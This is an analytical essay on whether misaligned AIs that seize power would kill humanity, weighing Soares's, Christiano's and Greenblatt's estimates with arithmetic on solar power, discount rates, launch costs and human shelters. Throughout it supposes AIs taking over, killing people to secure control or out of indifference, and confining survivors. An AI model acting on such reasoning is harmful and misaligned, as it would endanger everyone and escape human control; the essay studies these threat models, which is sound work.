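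One part of Soares's essay does rely on something close to total fungibility. He says that people haven't taken cows apart for spare parts mainly because they can't yet reassemble the parts into something more useful, and that an AI would take people apart once it could rearrange their atoms into better trading partners. An agent without that ability wouldn't have this reason to kill people, but Soares gives another that would still apply if it had weapons. He argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, so the agent might find it easier to kill them than to keep watch on them.

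An indifferent agent would leave the Earth habitable if further expansion stopped being worthwhile early enough. Suppose that adding solar panels stopped being worthwhile once the agent had 100 terawatts. At 200 kilowatts a hectare, the panels would cover 5 million square kilometres, more than half the area of the Sahara, but the heat would warm the Earth by less than 0.1 K. Most people could go on living where they do now. This outcome would depend on the price of solar panels, and if cheaper panels made 10,000 terawatts worthwhile, the agent would have no reason of its own to stop at 100.

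### A billionth of the universe

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who pioneered training models from human feedback, disagreed with Soares in the comments. He thinks an AI takeover has roughly even odds of killing billions of people, but not for their matter or energy, because he guesses that killing them could increase the AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth.

He calls the energy in the biosphere a "rounding error". He worries more about a wrecked climate, which he finds a much more plausible cause of death than a Dyson sphere. An AI that industrialised as fast as possible would destroy people's habitat along the way. Keeping the Earth livable would delay it by "more like a month than a year".

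To see why a month would matter so little, we need to know how quickly the universe moves out of reach. At the speed of light, a probe leaving today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away, or about 20 billion galaxies. Each year of delay takes about one light year off that radius. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about

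3 / 16.5 billion, or 1 in 5.5 billion.

That is three or four galaxies a year. A month's delay loses about 1 part in 66 billion.

Christiano argues that because sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources, even slight concern for them could decide whether they live. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks AIs could easily end up with some preference for or against the civilisation that made them, and that even a tiny preference would outweigh the gain from taking people's resources.

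He therefore thinks death through pure indifference is possible, but less likely than three other routes. AIs at war with each other might seize whatever they could. A fairly weak AI might kill people because it couldn't otherwise be sure of beating them. Or an AI might want something incompatible with human life, such as turning the Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

Soares answered that his essay was only about AIs that don't care at all. He accepted that an AI might well care slightly about something *like* humans, but thought it might then build an improved imitation and let the originals die. So the two largely agree that an indifferent agent in full control would make the Earth unlivable, but disagree about whether a powerful AI would be indifferent.

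### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, tries to turn this disagreement into probabilities. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and describes the notes as low-effort and very speculative. They assume that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power, and they give three reasons why people might die:

- Killing people helps the AIs take over or stay in power. Failed attempts could also kill many people.
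- Industrial expansion makes the Earth unlivable, and the AIs don't care enough to prevent it.
- The AIs want to kill people, or to change them so drastically that it amounts to killing them.

| Cause, given a takeover | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically changed | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
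| The takeover itself, if industry hasn't caused extinction | A quarter of people die on average | 5% |
| All causes | Half of people die on average | 25% |

These figures are personal judgements, but Greenblatt shows how he reached the ones for industrial expansion. Like Soares, he expects everyone to die if the AIs have no motive to keep people alive. He puts the chance of at least a slight motive at 85%, and the chance that a slight motive fails to save people at 20%. That gives a 68% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a motive exists and is enough, leaving a risk of about 32% that a large share of people die. He lowers this risk to 25% to account for the possibility that AIs care a lot or don't want to expand quickly.

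The 85% figure includes the possibility that an AI that cared nothing for people would keep them alive because another party would reward it for doing so. That party could be an alien civilisation the AI expects to meet, or one that it never meets but whose behaviour it can predict (known as acausal trade). The odds of either are hard to estimate. In later comments on the forum version, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would care enough about people, for their own reasons, to keep them alive at about 35%, and raised the estimated chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about the same figure.

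A reader of the Redwood Research version followed the same reasoning but couldn't put the chance of slight concern above 10–15%. The reader gives about 1% to the AI caring because of its training, arguing that if developers could make an AI care about people in a way that survived superintelligence, they could probably have prevented the takeover. The reader gives another 1% to acausal trade with humans elsewhere and 5–10% to dealings with aliens.

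If the chance that the AI has a motive to spare people is 12% instead of 85%, the chance that it has a strong enough one falls to about 10%. Industrial expansion would then kill most people about nine times out of ten. Nearly all of the difference comes from how likely the AI is to care, because it gives up the same amount to spare people in both calculations.

### Impatience, races and forgotten priorities

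Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would delay industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. He gives three cases in which a slight motive wouldn't justify even that short a delay.

One exception is an impatient AI, for which a month's delay loses much more than a millionth of what it values. Even a low discount rate is enough to create this exception. An agent that discounts at a rate *r* loses a share 1 − e⁻ʳᵀ of its future gains by waiting for a time *T*. For a month's delay, that share exceeds one millionth once *r* is above about 0.0012% a year. At 1% a year, which most investors would consider very patient, a month's delay loses about 0.08%, or more than 800 times Greenblatt's limit.

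He points out that impatient AIs would also have less reason to take over, because much of the value might be gone by the time they succeeded. That is true of very impatient AIs, but one that discounts at 1% a year would lose only about 5% of the value of a takeover that took five years. It could be patient enough to seize power and still be too impatient to spare people for the sake of a billionth-sized concern.

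Competition could have the same effect. If several AIs are racing and can't make a reliable agreement, one that pauses for a month falls behind the others. It ends up with about 94% of a rival's capacity if industry doubles every year, and half if industry doubles every month. If the AIs could all trust each other to wait, each would lose very little. Christiano considers conflict of this kind the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover, because going a couple of days faster can win one side a much larger share, even though it adds almost nothing to the total.

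The remaining case is an AI that would prefer to spare people but never gets around to it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their other work. A company might prefer not to flood a rare snail's only pond, but flood it anyway because nobody was assigned to check for snails. He thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might do better, and it is hard to see how a superintelligence could overlook 8 billion people. But it could easily put off deciding what to do about them until it was too late.

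### A share of resources or a fixed amount

Slight concern for people can also fail to protect them because a weak preference may not lead an AI to spend even a small share of its resources on them. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imagines someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. This person spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Likewise, an AI might prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them, but still prefer gaining a few extra galaxies to keeping the people.

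A billionth of the reachable universe is about 20 galaxies. An agent that would give up at most one galaxy to save people will let them die, as Theorem 3 of the resource model implies. An agent that sets aside for them a billionth of whatever it has would let them live.

Greenblatt replies that he means the second kind of concern, and that it isn't strange. Even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. Other commenters doubt that a superintelligence would share this attitude, and the example of one species isn't enough to show whether it would.

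### If space is hard to reach

The estimates so far express what an AI would give up by sparing the Earth as a fraction of the resources of billions of galaxies. That makes sense only if the AI can expand into space using few resources. If it can't, sparing the Earth would take a much larger share of the resources it can reach.

Suppose the Earth stays habitable only if the agent uses no more than 100 terawatts, and that it could otherwise use 10,000. Sparing the Earth would then mean giving up 99% of the power it could have had. Heat alone would allow a higher limit, but even at 2,000 terawatts the agent would give up 80%. An agent that can't leave the Earth would give this up for as long as it existed, while one that can leave would only have to wait until it had built enough elsewhere.

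Partial conversion therefore makes living things a less attractive source of matter and energy, because the agent gets less from stripping them. But if partial conversion also confines the agent to the Earth, the share of its potential resources that it gives up by leaving them a habitable planet can rise from less than a billionth to nearly all.

Whether an agent stuck on the Earth is more likely to spare us than one that can reach other galaxies depends on the form of its concern for us. An agent willing to give up only a billionth of its resources would spare the Earth if it could reach the galaxies, but not if it was stuck here. The result is reversed if the agent would give up a fixed amount of resources for us. Suppose it values people's survival as much as the output of one star. A year's delay in leaving for the galaxies would lose it three or four galaxies, so it wouldn't wait. If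 it could never leave the Earth, it would spare us, because it would be giving up only 9,900 terawatts, about one forty-billionth of the Sun's output.

How easily an AI could leave Earth depends partly on launch prices. Brown (2026), in *Sending a kilogram to orbit cost roughly $55,000*, reports that the price per kilogram has fallen from that Space Shuttle-era figure to a few thousand dollars. It might fall below $100, but only if rockets become fully reusable, fly often and carry full loads. Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, likewise conclude that how quickly computing could move to orbit depends on Starship, the large reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing.

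Even at the lower price, an agent couldn't afford to launch all of its industry from the ground. If each kilogram in orbit supports 30 watts, moving 10,000 terawatts of industry there would mean launching about 330 billion tonnes. That would cost more than 8,000 years of the world's present economic output at $3,000 a kilogram, and about 280 years at $100. An economy a thousand times larger could do it much sooner, but if it used as much energy per unit of output as ours does, it would already be releasing 20,000 terawatts of heat.

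The agent could instead launch a small set of machines that would build more from material on the Moon or the asteroids. A set weighing 100,000 tonnes would cost about $300 billion to launch at $3,000 a kilogram, which an agent in control of the world economy could easily pay. Building industry that can reproduce itself in space without supplies from Earth is harder than launching the machines, and nobody has done it. It wouldn't require molecular nanotechnology, but it would need mines, smelters and chip factories that work in a vacuum.

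It would also take time. At 30 watts a kilogram, those machines would start with 3 gigawatts and would have to double about 22 times to reach 10,000 terawatts. Industry on Earth, starting from 20 terawatts, would need only nine doublings. If both doubled every year, an agent that spared the Earth would reach its target about 13 years later than one that didn't. The agent could cut the delay to about six years by launching a hundred times as much, but that would cost $30 trillion at today's prices.

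Greenblatt thinks doing more of the growth in space would cause a delay of less than three years, and probably less than one. Industry would have to double every four weeks to fit 13 doublings into a year. That may be possible eventually, but it is much faster than the rates estimated from today's factories. The table compares the delays.

| Delay from sparing the Earth | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Loss at a 1% discount rate | Loss at a 10% discount rate |
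|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 in 66 billion | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 1 year | 1 in 5.5 billion | 1% | 9.5% |
| 13 years | 1 in 420 million | 12% | 73% |

Christiano and Greenblatt's conclusion still holds under slow conversion if the agent is perfectly patient and can eventually reach the stars. Even a 13-year delay would lose such an agent only a few billionths of what it could reach. The conclusion fails for an agent with any ordinary discount rate, which gives up more through restraint when industry is slow because it has to wait longer for the alternative.

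An indifferent agent wouldn't accept even a month's delay. If it had the machines, it would grow both on Earth and in space, and at first nearly all of those machines would be on Earth.

### Saving people without saving the Earth

An AI that cared slightly about people wouldn't necessarily care about the planet. Greenblatt notes that it might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive in shelters. It could industrialise at full speed until it could build the shelters, pause to move people in, and then resume. He thinks this would take less time than preserving the Earth. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs might use even fewer resources, perhaps a trillionth of the total. But many people would regard that as death, and nobody knows how to do it.

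An agent that can't leave the Earth would have to give up far less energy to save people than to save the planet. Yudkowsky points out that all human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts. Growing their food under lamps would take much more, because most of the energy is wasted. If 2% of the electricity ended up as food, feeding everyone would take about 40 terawatts. Adding the 20 terawatts people use today for everything else gives a rough total of 60 terawatts.

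| What the agent spares | What it gives up | Share of 10,000 TW |
|---|---|---|
| A habitable Earth, with a 100 TW limit | 9,900 TW | 99% |
| Everyone, in shelters | About 60 TW | 0.6% |
| A million people, in shelters | About 7 GW | Less than one millionth |
| No one | Nothing | 0% |

These figures leave out the resources needed to build the shelters, which could be large, but the rows differ so much that including them probably wouldn't change the order. An agent that would give up 1% of its power for people's sake would save everyone and let the biosphere die. One that would give up only a millionth could still prevent human extinction, but more than 99.9% of people would die. Wild animals and plants would survive only if the agent cared about them too, or if people persuaded it to leave room for them.

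Slight concern for people could also have much stranger results. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that very few ways of caring about people would leave them living well. An AI might edit people to suit its other preferences, as people might edit parasites out of nature if they could. It might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity's destruction. If it gave nearly equal weight to all living things, it might build a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous animals.

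The page offers these as examples rather than predictions, and most of them concern whether people would flourish, which requires more than survival. They are still a good reason not to treat Greenblatt's 85% as the chance of a pleasant future. People in a sealed shelter would depend on the agent for their air, food and light. It could move them, alter their surroundings or cut off these supplies, and they would have no way to leave.
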